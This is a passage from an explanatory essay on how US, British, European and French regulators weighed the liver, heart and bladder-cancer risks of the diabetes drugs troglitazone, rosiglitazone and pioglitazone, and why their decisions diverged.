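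That inference has a weakness, because the 94 cases omit testing's successes. If a patient's enzymes rose slowly and the doctor stopped the drug in time, the patient never developed liver failure and was not counted. An American study group that tracked acute liver failure recorded four troglitazone cases in the drug's first year and none after monthly testing began. But four is a small number, and doctors may simply have become more alert.

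The deaths in clinical trials are harder to explain away, because researchers tested those patients regularly. After Jones died, Rosa Delia Valenzuela died in a Warner-Lambert trial. She had developed liver failure about a month after starting the drug. Adrian Seay, who was tested monthly in another of the company's trials, died three days after the committee's vote.

Outside trials, few doctors followed the schedule. Wolfe obtained records from a teaching hospital where 91 patients had started troglitazone after the FDA began recommending tests. Only 36 had a liver test before treatment. Of 21 patients who started after December 1997 and stayed on the drug for at least six months, none had all seven recommended tests in that time. They averaged two tests, and six had none. These records came from only one hospital, but Graham found that over 99 per cent of patients who took the drug for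 four months or longer did not have the recommended tests.

A month before the committee met, FDA told Waxman that it had no data on how many patients were having the tests and generally no way to monitor this. Yet it expected further testing to reduce deaths, partly because most reported deaths were among patients whose doctors had not monitored them properly. But so few patients followed the schedule that most deaths would have been among poorly monitored patients even if the tests were useless.

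FDA's final report, which Graham drafted and the agency issued in December 2000, concluded that the repeated label changes and letters to doctors had not made troglitazone safer. Even if doctors had done every test, the testing would probably have prevented few cases of liver failure, and perhaps none. Weekly testing might have worked better. Doctors tested patients weekly when they prescribed clozapine, an antipsychotic that can dangerously lower white blood cell counts. But FDA had no power at the time to require a company to run such a programme, and few diabetes patients were getting even the monthly tests.

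### How often did troglitazone cause liver failure?

FDA eventually attributed 94 liver failures to the drug, 66 of them fatal, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). The true number depends on how many cases doctors never reported. Graham assumed that FDA had received reports of at most 10 per cent of cases, which raised the March 1999 count from 43 to about 430. FDA had told Waxman that under-reporting was perhaps less severe than usual because the warnings had alerted doctors to liver problems. Janet Woodcock, the director of FDA's drug centre, called Graham's figures "best guesses".

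Zerbe argued that if Graham were right, there would have been "an epidemic of liver failure". But 430 cases over two years, scattered across the country, would not look like an epidemic to any single hospital. Zerbe's own figure of 1 in 45,000 is also hard to reconcile with the reports. About 750,000 people had taken the drug, so the 43 confirmed cases alone amounted to 1 in 17,000. Zerbe's figure would require more than half of those cases to have had another cause. Warner-Lambert did argue that many of the patients had other conditions that could explain their liver failure.

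The final report estimated about one acute liver failure for every 1,000 person-years of treatment, a person-year being one patient taking the drug for one year. The rate in the general population was about one per million person-years, so troglitazone multiplied the risk roughly a thousandfold. The report's estimate includes an adjustment for missing reports, but the FDA also had figures from three clinical studies that followed known groups of patients. Those figures ranged from 1.2 to 17 liver failures per 1,000 person-years.

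The range is so wide because each study had few cases. Jones was one of 580 people taking troglitazone in the NIH trial. At the normal rate, the chance of even one acute liver failure in a year in a group that size would be about 1 in 1,700. Her death is therefore good evidence that the drug could destroy a healthy person's liver, but a single case is very weak evidence of how often it did so.

The two sides also disagreed about long-term use, which mattered a great deal because patients might take the drug for decades. Warner-Lambert told the committee that it knew of no acute liver failure after more than 11 months of treatment, and Graham conceded that he knew of no patient who had died after taking the drug for a year. By February 2000, FDA had reports from patients who had taken it for 8 to 18 months. Graham and colleagues later found a raised risk until at least the 26th month, by which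 time between 1 in 600 and 1 in 1,500 patients had developed liver failure because of the drug.

### Could FDA have acted in 1997?

In January 2000 Graham and several other FDA doctors concluded that troglitazone should be withdrawn. Lumpkin was not persuaded and told them to also assess two newer thiazolidinediones, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. Warner-Lambert proposed to keep selling troglitazone for up to two years while it ran new studies. On March 3 Graham wrote to Lumpkin and 13 other officials that no data anywhere suggested that monthly tests could prevent liver failure. Robert Misbin, an FDA diabetes specialist who had supported the drug's approval, sent internal emails to members of Congress, and the FDA opened an investigation into the leak.

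On March 21 the FDA asked Warner-Lambert to stop sales. The company agreed but maintained that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to BioCentury's *Warner-Lambert discontinues Rezulin sales* (2000). So in the United States, as in Britain, the company withdrew the drug before the regulator ordered it to.

Edwin Gale, a British diabetes specialist who has testified as an expert witness in litigation over the drug, argues that FDA could have reached this decision from the data available in late 1997. The evidence supports him about the danger itself. The MCA based its conclusion on the reports of November 1997, and no reassuring safety data appeared in the following two years. Even the trials before approval suggested the danger. Using a guess that one in five of the patients with the highest enzyme levels would have gone on to liver failure, Wolfe calculated a rate of 1 in 2,500, not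 far from Graham's estimate.

FDA may also have lacked some of the evidence for most of 1997. Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting a Criminal Investigation of Warner Lambert/Parke Davis* alleged that the company had compiled its cases of liver damage by February 3, before the drug went on sale, but did not send FDA the compilation until October 21. The company replied that the data were on the drug's label, so FDA must have had them.

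Gale's argument is weaker on the liver tests. In December 1997 nobody had tried monthly testing on a large scale, and the trial patients with the highest enzyme levels had all recovered after stopping the drug, so the FDA could reasonably have hoped that the tests would work. That hope became much harder to defend in May 1998, when Jones died despite regular tests. By March 1999 Graham had made most of the arguments he would use a year later.

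FDA said it acted when it did because patients now had safer drugs of the same class. Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, which regulators later split over too, had gone on sale in the United States in mid-1999. After up to nine months of experience with them, FDA (2000) concluded that they offered the same benefits as troglitazone with less risk to the liver. Waiting for that experience made some sense, because troglitazone's liver failures had come to light only seven months after its launch. FDA was also right about the liver risk. According to NIH, the newer drugs have only rarely caused acute liver injury.

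But this defence works only if some patients needed a thiazolidinedione. FDA had told the MCA in October 1998 that it had no recent data showing additional benefits, and American doctors could already choose among nine other diabetes pills. A patient would also have to take troglitazone for years before it could help prevent blindness or amputation, whereas the liver could fail within weeks. The MCA compared troglitazone with all existing treatments and found that it added nothing. In its explanation in 2000, FDA compared it only with its two closest relatives, which had not been on sale when the British refused to allow troglitazone back on the market.

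Gale suggests that troglitazone looked more valuable in America partly because the FDA had kept metformin off the market there for about 25 years. Metformin, an older pill that also improves the body's response to insulin, was long established in Europe. It is a chemical relative of phenformin, which the health secretary suspended in 1977. Without metformin, American doctors had relied on insulin and the sulfonylureas, so they welcomed a pill that worked differently.

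By the time troglitazone went on sale, though, American doctors could prescribe metformin, which became the country's best-selling diabetes pill. FDA could therefore have made the same comparison as the MCA. Metformin's long absence better explains the loyalty of the doctors who urged FDA to keep troglitazone. As late as March 24, 1999, two leaders of the Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, wrote to the agency that the drug was essential for some patients and should remain widely available.

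## Rosiglitazone in 2010: suspended in Europe, restricted in the United States

Rosiglitazone was one of the two newer drugs that, in FDA's view, had made troglitazone unnecessary by 2000. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold it as Avandia, and by the end of 2006 it was bringing in about $3 billion a year. Rosiglitazone was much less toxic to the liver than troglitazone, but researchers began to suspect that it caused heart attacks. On September 23, 2010, EMA recommended suspending it throughout the European Union. FDA announced the same day that a limited group of Americans could keep taking it.

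According to The Hospitalist's *EMA Suspends Rosiglitazone; Defends Time Taken*, the agencies had been in close contact, and EMA officials told reporters that both had used the same data. So neither missing evidence nor a late review can explain the split.

### Different licences from the start

FDA approved rosiglitazone in May 1999 as a first-line treatment, which patients could take without trying anything else first. The agency was under pressure to find a safer substitute for troglitazone. EMA's committee for human medicines rejected rosiglitazone that October, and the company appealed. In July 2000 the European Commission approved it, but only as a second-line treatment added to an older diabetes pill. The licence excluded patients with heart failure. It also excluded anyone taking insulin, because patients on both drugs had developed heart failure more often than patients on insulin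 alone.

*The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) calls this contrast remarkable because the agencies had similar data. But Europe's caution was limited. *Rosiglitazone* (Cohen, 2010), a BMJ investigation, reports that Silvio Garattini, a member of the European committee, complained that the committee had reversed its rejection of the drug without new evidence. The committee did make the company promise a long trial of the drug's effects on the heart, which became known as RECORD. FDA did not order a heart-safety trial until 2007.

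The agencies also differed on whether patients could take rosiglitazone with insulin. In 2001 FDA refused to approve the combination, and its reviewers asked for longer trials showing that it reduced illness and death. FDA approved the combination in February 2003 without such trials, based on a 220-patient study described in Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *GSK Avandia/insulin approval*. In 2007 FDA pooled the available trials, found more heart failure and more myocardial ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) among patients taking both drugs, and then advised against combining them. That October, however, EMA's committee removed its ban on the combination.

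The agencies were converging, though their decisions look directly contradictory. FDA started from an approval and EMA from a ban, and they ended up with similar labels that warned about the combination without forbidding it. EMA's timing is still hard to understand, because it relaxed its rule just as the evidence against the combination was growing.

The bigger dispute of 2007 was over heart attacks. In May, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 trials and reported that rosiglitazone raised the risk by 43 per cent. FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the data suggested a higher risk of ischaemia, and then 22 to 1 to keep the drug on sale (Healio, 2010). FDA added a boxed warning and ordered GSK to run TIDE, a trial comparing rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone, the other drug in its class still on sale. EMA also kept rosiglitazone on sale, but told doctors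 not to give it to patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina. As late as March 2010, its committee recommended renewing the licence for another five years.

### The evidence on heart attacks

Unlike liver failure, heart attacks are common among people with type 2 diabetes, whichever drug they take. The designers of TIDE assumed that about 20 in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack or stroke, or die of a cardiovascular cause, each year. Kristina Dunder, the EMA committee member in charge of rosiglitazone, estimated that it raised the risk of cardiovascular events by 20 to 40 per cent. On those figures, it would cause four to eight extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. That is several times the rate at which troglitazone caused liver failure, though more of the patients would survive. Yet a doctor with 50 patients on rosiglitazone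 would expect one event a year if the drug had no effect and perhaps 1.3 if it raised the risk, and could never notice the difference.

Regulators therefore had to rely on statistics. The table shows the main results available in 2010, taken from the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for AVAGLIM* (2010). AVAGLIM was a pill that combined rosiglitazone with another drug. Each figure is roughly the risk on rosiglitazone divided by the risk on the comparison treatment, so 1 means no difference. The range in brackets is the 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for flaws in a study.

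| Evidence | Rosiglitazone compared with | Heart attacks | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 56 trials | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | Cardiovascular death: 1.03 (0.78–1.36) |
| FDA, 52 short trials | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.80 (1.03–3.25) | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death: 1.44 (0.95–2.20) |
| RECORD trial | Metformin plus a sulfonylurea | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | Heart failure: 2.10 (1.35–3.27) |
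| Graham, Medicare records | Pioglitazone | 1.06 (0.96–1.18) | Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or death: 1.18 (1.12–1.23) |
| BARI 2D trial | No thiazolidinedione | 0.82 (0.58–1.14) | Heart failure: 1.16 (0.85–1.58) |

Nissen and Wolski could do their first analysis because GSK had agreed to publish its trial results online, including those for rosiglitazone, to settle a New York lawsuit over the antidepressant Paxil. Their 2010 update covered 56 trials and about 35,500 patients. Most of the trials were short and not designed to study the heart, so no independent panel had confirmed the heart attacks they reported. Nissen and Wolski had only a summary of each trial, not the patients' records. Fifteen of the trials reported no heart attacks. The result for cardiovascular deaths depended heavily on the RECORD trial. Excluding it raised the ratio from 1.03 to 1.46, but raised the ratio for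 heart attacks only from 1.28 to 1.39.

FDA's statisticians did have patients' records, but they had very few heart attacks to count: 45 among 10,039 patients on rosiglitazone and 20 among 6,956 in the comparison groups. More than two thirds of the rosiglitazone patients were in trials lasting two to six months, and EMA's committee doubted that a drug could clog arteries that quickly. FDA also pooled 29 trials of pioglitazone and got a heart-attack ratio of 0.91 (0.53–1.53). Pouwels and van Grootheest think the contrast with rosiglitazone did most to persuade FDA's advisers that pioglitazone was safer. The comparison is shaky, though, because the two drugs were mostly measured against different things. In the rosiglitazone analysis, 81 per cent of the patients were in placebo-controlled trials, compared with 39 per cent in the pioglitazone analysis.

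RECORD was GSK's only large trial designed to test rosiglitazone's effect on the heart. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea to add either rosiglitazone or the other of those two drugs. Over an average of five and a half years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group were hospitalised for a cardiovascular problem or died of one. The result met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent. But the count included many hospital stays unrelated to heart attacks. For heart attacks alone, the results were compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall to a 63 per cent rise.

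RECORD was also open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. A panel that did not know the treatments judged possible heart attacks, but it saw only the cases that the trial's staff referred. If staff were slower to refer patients on rosiglitazone, the panel could not correct for that. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, reviewed the files of 549 patients and found 70 serious problems, and four out of five favoured rosiglitazone. Staff had failed to refer eight patients to the panel, all of whom were taking rosiglitazone. Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have raised the ratio to 1.4 and made it statistically significant.

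Only 100 of the 549 files were a random sample. The rest came from patients whose cases had already caused disputes, so the trial probably had a lower error rate than these files suggest. But Marciniak read almost equal numbers from each treatment group, and choosing difficult files does not explain why most of the errors favored the same group. GSK replied that an FDA inspection had found no systematic problem that would make the data unreliable.

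The epidemiologist David Graham, who had pressed for troglitazone's removal, compared 227,571 patients aged 65 or over who had started rosiglitazone or pioglitazone under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Those on rosiglitazone had more strokes, more heart failure and more deaths, but not significantly more heart attacks, the harm that had started the controversy. Graham had no information on smoking or on how long patients had had diabetes. After the publicity of 2007, doctors may also have chosen between the two drugs according to a patient's health, which could have skewed the results in either direction.

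In BARI 2D, by contrast, the almost 1,000 patients who took rosiglitazone did slightly better than those who took no drug of its class. All 2,368 patients in the trial had heart disease, and it recorded 253 heart attacks, about four times as many as FDA's pooled trials. But doctors chose who took rosiglitazone, so the comparison was not randomised.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because an increase in heart attacks of about 10 per cent falls within every range in the table, assuming that pioglitazone has no effect. An increase of 30 per cent is above the ranges for Graham's data and BARI 2D, and no increase is slightly below the ranges for the two pooled analyses. Heart failure was hardly in dispute, since RECORD had shown that rosiglitazone doubled the risk. But regulators had known about that risk from the start, and pioglitazone also carried it.

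### The decisions of September 23

The EMA's committee accepted that the extra cardiovascular risk was modest, but it found that rosiglitazone had no unique advantage over other treatments to offset that risk. Several of those treatments had become available since 2000. The committee also could not identify patients for whom the drug would be safe, because everyone with type 2 diabetes already has a raised risk of heart disease.

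EMA also did not trust doctors to follow the label. It had searched the records of more than 430 British general practices and found that about 8 per cent of patients on rosiglitazone had, or had once had, heart failure or acute coronary syndrome, either of which should have ruled out the drug. Another 9 per cent had other forms of coronary disease. EMA had not checked the diagnoses, and the data came from one country and stopped in November 2009. Still, 8 per cent is a modest failure compared with the failure of liver testing for troglitazone. The warnings did not keep every at-risk patient off rosiglitazone, but the figure does not show that doctors generally ignored them.

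GSK offered that September to accept tighter rules on who could prescribe rosiglitazone, and to limit it to patients also taking metformin. The committee replied that these measures were not practical. Its expert advisers had already objected that sending patients to hospital specialists for a diabetes pill went against the move towards treating diabetes in general practice. The European Medicines Agency (2010) said it would lift the suspension only if GSK produced convincing data identifying a group of patients in whom the benefits outweighed the risks. On December 3, the Commission made the suspension binding.

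In July, FDA had asked 33 outside advisers what to do about rosiglitazone. Twelve voted to withdraw it, ten to restrict it and strengthen the warnings, seven only to strengthen the warnings, and three to change nothing. Cohen observed that either side could cite this result as support, because 20 members wanted the drug to stay on sale but 22 wanted FDA to restrict or remove it.

The FDA restricted rosiglitazone through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). New patients could take it only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided with their doctor, for medical reasons, not to take pioglitazone. Existing users could continue if they seemed to be benefiting. Doctors had to document that each patient qualified, and patients had to confirm that they understood the risk.

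Three FDA leaders, Janet Woodcock, Joshua Sharfstein and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, defended this choice in *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone* (2010). They rejected a label change alone because doctors do not always read new warnings. They also decided against withdrawal, because the drug controlled blood sugar and a few patients might have run out of alternatives. For example, a patient who had once had bladder cancer might want to avoid pioglitazone, which the FDA was investigating for a possible link to that disease.

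Both agencies kept rosiglitazone on sale in 2007 but acted against it in 2010. Pouwels and van Grootheest argue that the evidence had not become much clearer by then, and that a higher risk of cardiovascular death even looked less likely than before. In 2007, however, the agencies could say that they were waiting for the RECORD trial. By the summer of 2010, RECORD had reported without settling the matter, and FDA had stopped the TIDE trial from enrolling new patients, although its own advisers had voted to continue the trial. TIDE had recruited 1,332 of a planned 16,000 people. EMA's committee had been counting on TIDE but now seriously doubted that it would ever provide an answer, so FDA's decision to stop enrollment helped remove Europe's option of waiting.

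Britain's Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the MHRA, had already voted unanimously for withdrawal on July 15, and the MHRA agreed that rosiglitazone "no longer has a place on the UK market". But the MHRA pursued a withdrawal through the European review instead of using its emergency power to act alone. On July 26 it wrote to doctors, advising them only to consider alternatives "where appropriate". Patients learned of the vote from Cohen's article in September. British doctors therefore went on prescribing the drug for two months while their regulator thought it should be withdrawn.

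### Did the agencies differ only in their tools?

Officials at both agencies played down the disagreement. Healio's *FDA restricts rosiglitazone use* (2010) reports Hamburg as saying that FDA and EMA had "evaluated the same evidence and reached similar conclusions", and that their approaches differed partly because they had different tools. Hans-Georg Eichler, EMA's senior medical officer, said much the same. Europe had already restricted the drug heavily and some doctors had prescribed it outside those limits, so suspension was the best option left. The British Journal of Cardiology's *Rosiglitazone suspended in Europe* (2010) reports an EMA spokesperson as adding that FDA had no equivalent to Europe's power to suspend a drug.

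The REMS gave the FDA an option between a warning that doctors might not read and complete withdrawal. The EMA had no equally direct way to control individual prescriptions in every member state. The two decisions also differed less in practice than the headlines suggested, since Nissen expected very few Americans would still get the drug.

But the power to impose a REMS would not have helped EMA, because EMA would have had to decide which patients to admit and had just concluded that it could not identify any who should take the drug. Pouwels and van Grootheest make this objection, arguing that FDA's decision implies that the benefits exceed the risks for the patients who qualify, while EMA said that no such group could be found. Britain's commission had reached the same conclusion as EMA, according to the government's *Rosiglitazone* (2010).

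When FDA's leaders addressed the point that no predefined group of patients was known to do better on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone, they did not dispute it. They did not claim to have data showing that some patients did better on the drug, but argued that individual patients with few options left, once properly informed, might reasonably accept an uncertain risk. EMA wanted GSK to prove that a suitable group existed, whereas FDA was willing to let doctors and patients judge suitability case by case. The agencies therefore disagreed less about the drug's benefits than about who had to prove them, and a difference in legal tools does not explain that disagreement.

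The regulators did not quite agree on the harm either, though both read the evidence cautiously. EMA's committee concluded that rosiglitazone increased patients' risk of cardiovascular harm. In an internal memorandum, Woodcock called the evidence of ischaemic risk "not robust or consistent" and treated whether the risk existed as an open question, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*. She restricted the drug because several sources raised concern and nothing reliable refuted them.

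FDA could not easily have suspended an ordinary drug, but it could have asked GSK to withdraw rosiglitazone. It had removed troglitazone ten years earlier simply by asking the company. FDA's leaders gave reasons for keeping rosiglitazone on the market, and never suggested that they wanted it gone but lacked the means to remove it.

The best evidence against the official account comes from inside the FDA. Its Office of New Drugs, which approves medicines, wanted to keep rosiglitazone on sale. Its Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors medicines after approval, had wanted to remove it since 2007, arguing that the possible harm was too serious to wait for proof. Woodcock split the difference, in the words of the Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010). The two offices worked under the same laws, with the same tools and files, yet they disagreed as sharply as the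 two continents did. So did the 33 advisers, who all chose from the same list of options. Pouwels and van Grootheest note that if the surveillance office had had the final say, the United States would probably have withdrawn rosiglitazone in 2007, three years before Europe.

Access to data does not explain the split either. FDA requires companies to submit individual patients' case reports, while EMA generally starts from companies' summaries and may ask for more. FDA therefore knew more about RECORD's faults than anyone else outside GSK. Yet FDA kept the drug on the market, while EMA, which had accepted RECORD's main result a few months earlier, suspended it.

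### What happened afterwards

FDA ordered GSK to pay for an independent, patient-by-patient re-examination of RECORD, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out. The re-examination found no significant difference between rosiglitazone and the older drugs in heart attacks, strokes, or deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes, according to The Medical Letter's *Rosiglitazone (Avandia) Unbound*. Patients on rosiglitazone still had more heart attacks, but MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions* notes that chance could explain the excess.

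In November 2013 FDA lifted the restrictions on prescribing and dispensing, so doctors and patients no longer had to enrol in a special programme and ordinary pharmacies could supply the drug again. Woodcock said the agency's concern was "considerably reduced". In December 2015 FDA ended the rest of the REMS, which by then consisted of training for doctors (FDA, 2015).

The re-examination answered part of Marciniak's criticism, because Duke's reviewers could now count heart attacks that were in patients' files but that staff had failed to refer. They could not recover events that nobody had written down, or follow up patients who had left the trial years before. RECORD was also still too small in 2013, as it had been in 2009, to rule out a substantial increase in heart attacks. Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, called the episode a case of regulatory hubris and pointed out that even the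 studies before approval had shown a worrying excess of ischaemic events, with a ratio of 1.8 (0.9–3.6).

Later work lowered the estimated risk of heart attack but did not clear the drug. In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues analysed 33 trials in the BMJ, using individual records that GSK had released for about 21,000 patients. For most of the trials that earlier analyses had covered, they found more heart attacks in these records than in GSK's summaries. Patients on rosiglitazone were 33 per cent more likely to have a heart attack, develop heart failure or die (ratio 1.33, confidence interval 1.09–1.61). Most of that increase came from heart failure, for which the ratio was 1.54 (1.14–2.09). For heart attacks alone it was 1.17 (0.92–1.51), close to RECORD's original figure and compatible with no effect.

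Rosiglitazone never returned to the European market and is no longer authorised there. In the United States, FDA never ordered it off the market, and both Avandia and generic versions were still approved when the REMS ended, but few doctors wanted it by then. A commentary printed with The Hospitalist's *Rosiglitazone* compared FDA's reversal to putting spoiled milk back in the refrigerator.

The new analysis of RECORD reopened the American market but not the European one, because the agencies had set different conditions for changing their minds. The FDA had said it would reconsider if better data showed less harm than suspected, and the new analysis did. The EMA had asked for evidence that some group of patients clearly benefited, which reassuring results about heart attacks could not provide.

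FDA judged the evidence on heart attacks more accurately when it called it concerning but not definitive, which is still a fair description. EMA was probably too confident about heart attacks, but it has the better case on the overall balance, because rosiglitazone does cause heart failure and nobody has identified patients who need it and could not manage on something else. Which agency decided correctly depends on whether a regulator's job is to keep drugs that add nothing off the market, as EMA did, or to leave informed patients a choice until the harm is proved, as FDA did. That question cannot be settled with the later data.

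Fortunately, the answer mattered little by then, because Europeans who lost rosiglitazone could take pioglitazone or a newer drug, and the few Americans who kept it had signed a statement of the risks. The most important decisions came earlier. If rosiglitazone caused many heart attacks, it caused most of them before 2007, while both agencies allowed its sale without a trial that could have detected them.

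## Pioglitazone in 2011: stopped in France while the rest of Europe kept it

After Europe suspended rosiglitazone, pioglitazone was the only drug of its class left on the French market. The Japanese company Takeda sold it as Actos, and about 230,000 people in France were taking it. On June 9, 2011, the French medicines agency, then called Afssaps, suspended its use because of a risk of bladder cancer. A day later Germany's regulator, BfArM, advised doctors not to start new patients on it. The EMA was still reviewing the drug, and in July it recommended keeping it on sale with new warnings.

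France and Germany acted on their own, even though pioglitazone had a single EU-wide licence and the same European review covered both countries.

### What the first studies found

Pioglitazone first came under suspicion because male rats on the highest dose developed bladder tumours, though female rats and mice did not. Takeda suggested that the drug caused urinary stones, which irritated the rats' bladders. But Afssaps' *Données disponibles au 31 mai 2010 sur la sécurité de la PIOGLITAZONE* (2011) reports a follow-up study which found that crystals in the urine worsened the abnormal growth without being its main cause, so nobody could rule out a risk to humans. In PROactive, a placebo-controlled trial, 14 of the 2,605 patients on pioglitazone developed bladder cancer, compared with 6 on placebo, a difference just small enough that chance could reasonably explain it.

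French doctors and patients had reported 46 cases by the end of May 2011. But 42 of those reports arrived in 2011, after the FDA had publicised the possible risk, and Afssaps thought the publicity probably explained the surge.

Two cohort studies, which followed large groups of patients through their records, provided better evidence. *Risk of bladder cancer among diabetic patients treated with pioglitazone* (Lewis, Ferrara and colleagues, 2011) reported interim results from a ten-year study at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health plan with about 3.2 million members. Takeda had commissioned the study at FDA's prompting. When FDA announced in September 2010 that it was examining the interim results, Afssaps responded by asking France's national health insurer to run a similar study on far more people. The insurer's researchers presented their findings to Afssaps on the day of the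 suspension and published them the next year in *Pioglitazone and risk of bladder cancer among diabetic patients in France* (Neumann, Weill and colleagues, 2012).

The hazard ratios below compare the rate of new bladder cancers among people who had taken pioglitazone with the rate among other people with diabetes.

| | Kaiser Permanente, interim | French health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 193,099 | 1,491,060 |
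| Of whom took pioglitazone | 30,173 | 155,535 |
| Period covered | 1997 to April 2008 | 2006 to 2009 |
| Bladder cancers among users | 90 | 175 |
| Bladder cancers among others | 791 | 1,841 |
| Hazard ratio, any use | 1.2 (0.9–1.5) | 1.22 (1.05–1.43) |
| Hazard ratio, two years' use or more | 1.4 (1.03–2.0) | 1.36 (1.04–1.79) |

In France the risk also rose with the total dose. The hazard ratio was 1.75 (1.22–2.50) among people who had taken at least 28,000 mg, or about two and a half years at 30 mg a day.

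The Californian and French studies produced almost identical estimates of the risk, although FDA (2011) reported that the Californian data showed no overall increase and the French data showed a statistically significant one. The French study had about twice as many cancers among pioglitazone users, which narrowed its confidence interval enough to put the lower end above 1.

The French study had no data on smoking, a major cause of bladder cancer, but this probably did not create the result. Pioglitazone users were less likely than other patients to have a hospital diagnosis related to tobacco, and they did not have more lung cancer. The Californian researchers did adjust for smoking and got a similar figure. A greater concern is that the result weakened when the analysis left out everyone who had already filled a prescription for pioglitazone in the first half of 2006. The hazard ratio fell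 only to 1.17, but the confidence interval widened to 0.94–1.47, which includes the possibility of no effect. EMA's committee concluded on June 23 that the study strengthened the signal of a small risk but had "several methodological limitations" (European Medicines Agency (2011)).

### How the same figures allowed opposite decisions

In the French cohort, about 49 of every 100,000 pioglitazone users developed bladder cancer each year. If the hazard ratio of 1.22 was right and the drug was the cause, pioglitazone accounted for about 9 of those 49 cases. Among 230,000 French patients, that is about 20 extra cancers a year, with a range of about 5 to 34 across the confidence interval. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only cancers that hospitals had treated fairly aggressively.

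The FDA's estimate, based on the Californian data, was more alarming at 27.5 extra cases per 100,000 person-years among people who had taken the drug for more than a year. If that rate applied to every French patient, it would mean 63 extra cancers a year. But the hazard ratio behind the estimate was 1.4, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.1, so the data were also compatible with no extra cancers.

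An official could therefore believe that pioglitazone probably caused some bladder cancer without knowing whether it caused five cases a year in France or several dozen. The intervals also account only for chance, not for bias. If doctors tested pioglitazone users' urine slightly more often than other patients', they would find more early cancers, and that small bias could produce a hazard ratio of 1.05.

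The agencies largely agreed on how much pioglitazone raised the risk of bladder cancer. Afssaps' *Suspension de l'utilisation des médicaments contenant de la pioglitazone* (2011) called the increase "faible", or slight. In July the European Medicines Agency called it small, citing studies with relative risks between 1.12 and 1.33. It had also pooled the randomised trials, in which 19 of 12,506 patients on pioglitazone had bladder cancer, against 7 of 10,212 patients not taking it. The risk was roughly double in the pioglitazone group, but with so few cases, a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of about 0.9 to 5.3.

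The French and European committees disagreed about the benefits. The French committee judged the benefit-risk balance now unfavourable. EMA's committee concluded that some patients could not be adequately treated with anything else, and that the benefits outweighed the risks in patients who responded to the drug. It told doctors not to prescribe pioglitazone to anyone who had ever had bladder cancer or who had unexplained visible blood in their urine, and to review each patient after three to six months. FDA was less strict in its new label, ruling the drug out only for people with active bladder cancer and advising caution for those with a history of it.

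EMA's position seems inconsistent with its decision on rosiglitazone ten months earlier. It had suspended that drug because it could not identify a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. It said such patients existed for pioglitazone, but that it could not narrow the licence any further, so it left doctors to identify them. FDA had used similar reasoning to keep rosiglitazone. EMA probably considered that patients taken off rosiglitazone could switch to pioglitazone, but that withdrawing pioglitazone too would leave them no drug of the same class.

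Bladder cancer was also a small part of the comparison between pioglitazone's benefits and harms. If 20 in every 1,000 patients have a serious cardiovascular event each year, as the designers of the TIDE trial assumed, a drug that cut those events by 1 per cent would prevent 20 of them per 100,000 patients, about twice the number of extra bladder cancers in the central French estimate. Pioglitazone's known harms, which included heart failure and broken bones in women, could outweigh the cancers just as easily. Such a small number of extra cancers could change the French committee's conclusion only if it already thought that the drug's benefits barely exceeded its other harms.

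### Acting before the European review

Afssaps's drug-safety committee had proposed suspending pioglitazone, but on April 7 the licensing committee chose to wait for the French cohort results and the European review. Afssaps warned doctors about the risk on April 19. In June, once the cohort results arrived, the licensing committee no longer waited for the European review, which EMA had begun in March. The head of Afssaps said France had asked for that review, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Le directeur général de l'AFSSAPS s'explique*.

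France acted first by using the emergency power that European Union rules give each member state. That power covers only a drug's use, so the European authorities kept control of the licence.

The suspension was probably not urgent. At 20 extra cancers a year, the six weeks between the French decision and EMA's opinion would mean about two or three cases. Afssaps told doctors to immediately stop prescribing the drug, but the suspension formally took effect only on July 11, to give patients time to find another treatment (Fédération des Diabétiques, 2011). EMA gave its opinion ten days later. But nobody could be sure in June that EMA would finish so soon, and an agency that believes a drug does more harm than good has little reason to let doctors start new patients on it.

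Afssaps kept the French suspension in place after EMA's opinion, as it could until the Commission issued its decision. The health minister, Xavier Bertrand, said there would be a "bras de fer", a trial of strength, if the Commission tried to force Actos back onto the French market, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pioglitazone la France prête au bras de fer avec l'Europe*.

The Commission asked EMA's committee to clarify its opinion. In October the committee confirmed that opinion, stressing that doctors should use pioglitazone only when metformin was unsuitable or had not worked well enough (European Medicines Agency, 2011). French health insurance stopped paying for the drug on December 1. In June 2012 it was still not on sale in France, according to ANSM (2012), the agency that replaced Afssaps. A European licence does not oblige a company to sell a drug or an insurer to pay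 for it, so France could remain without pioglitazone whatever the Commission decided.

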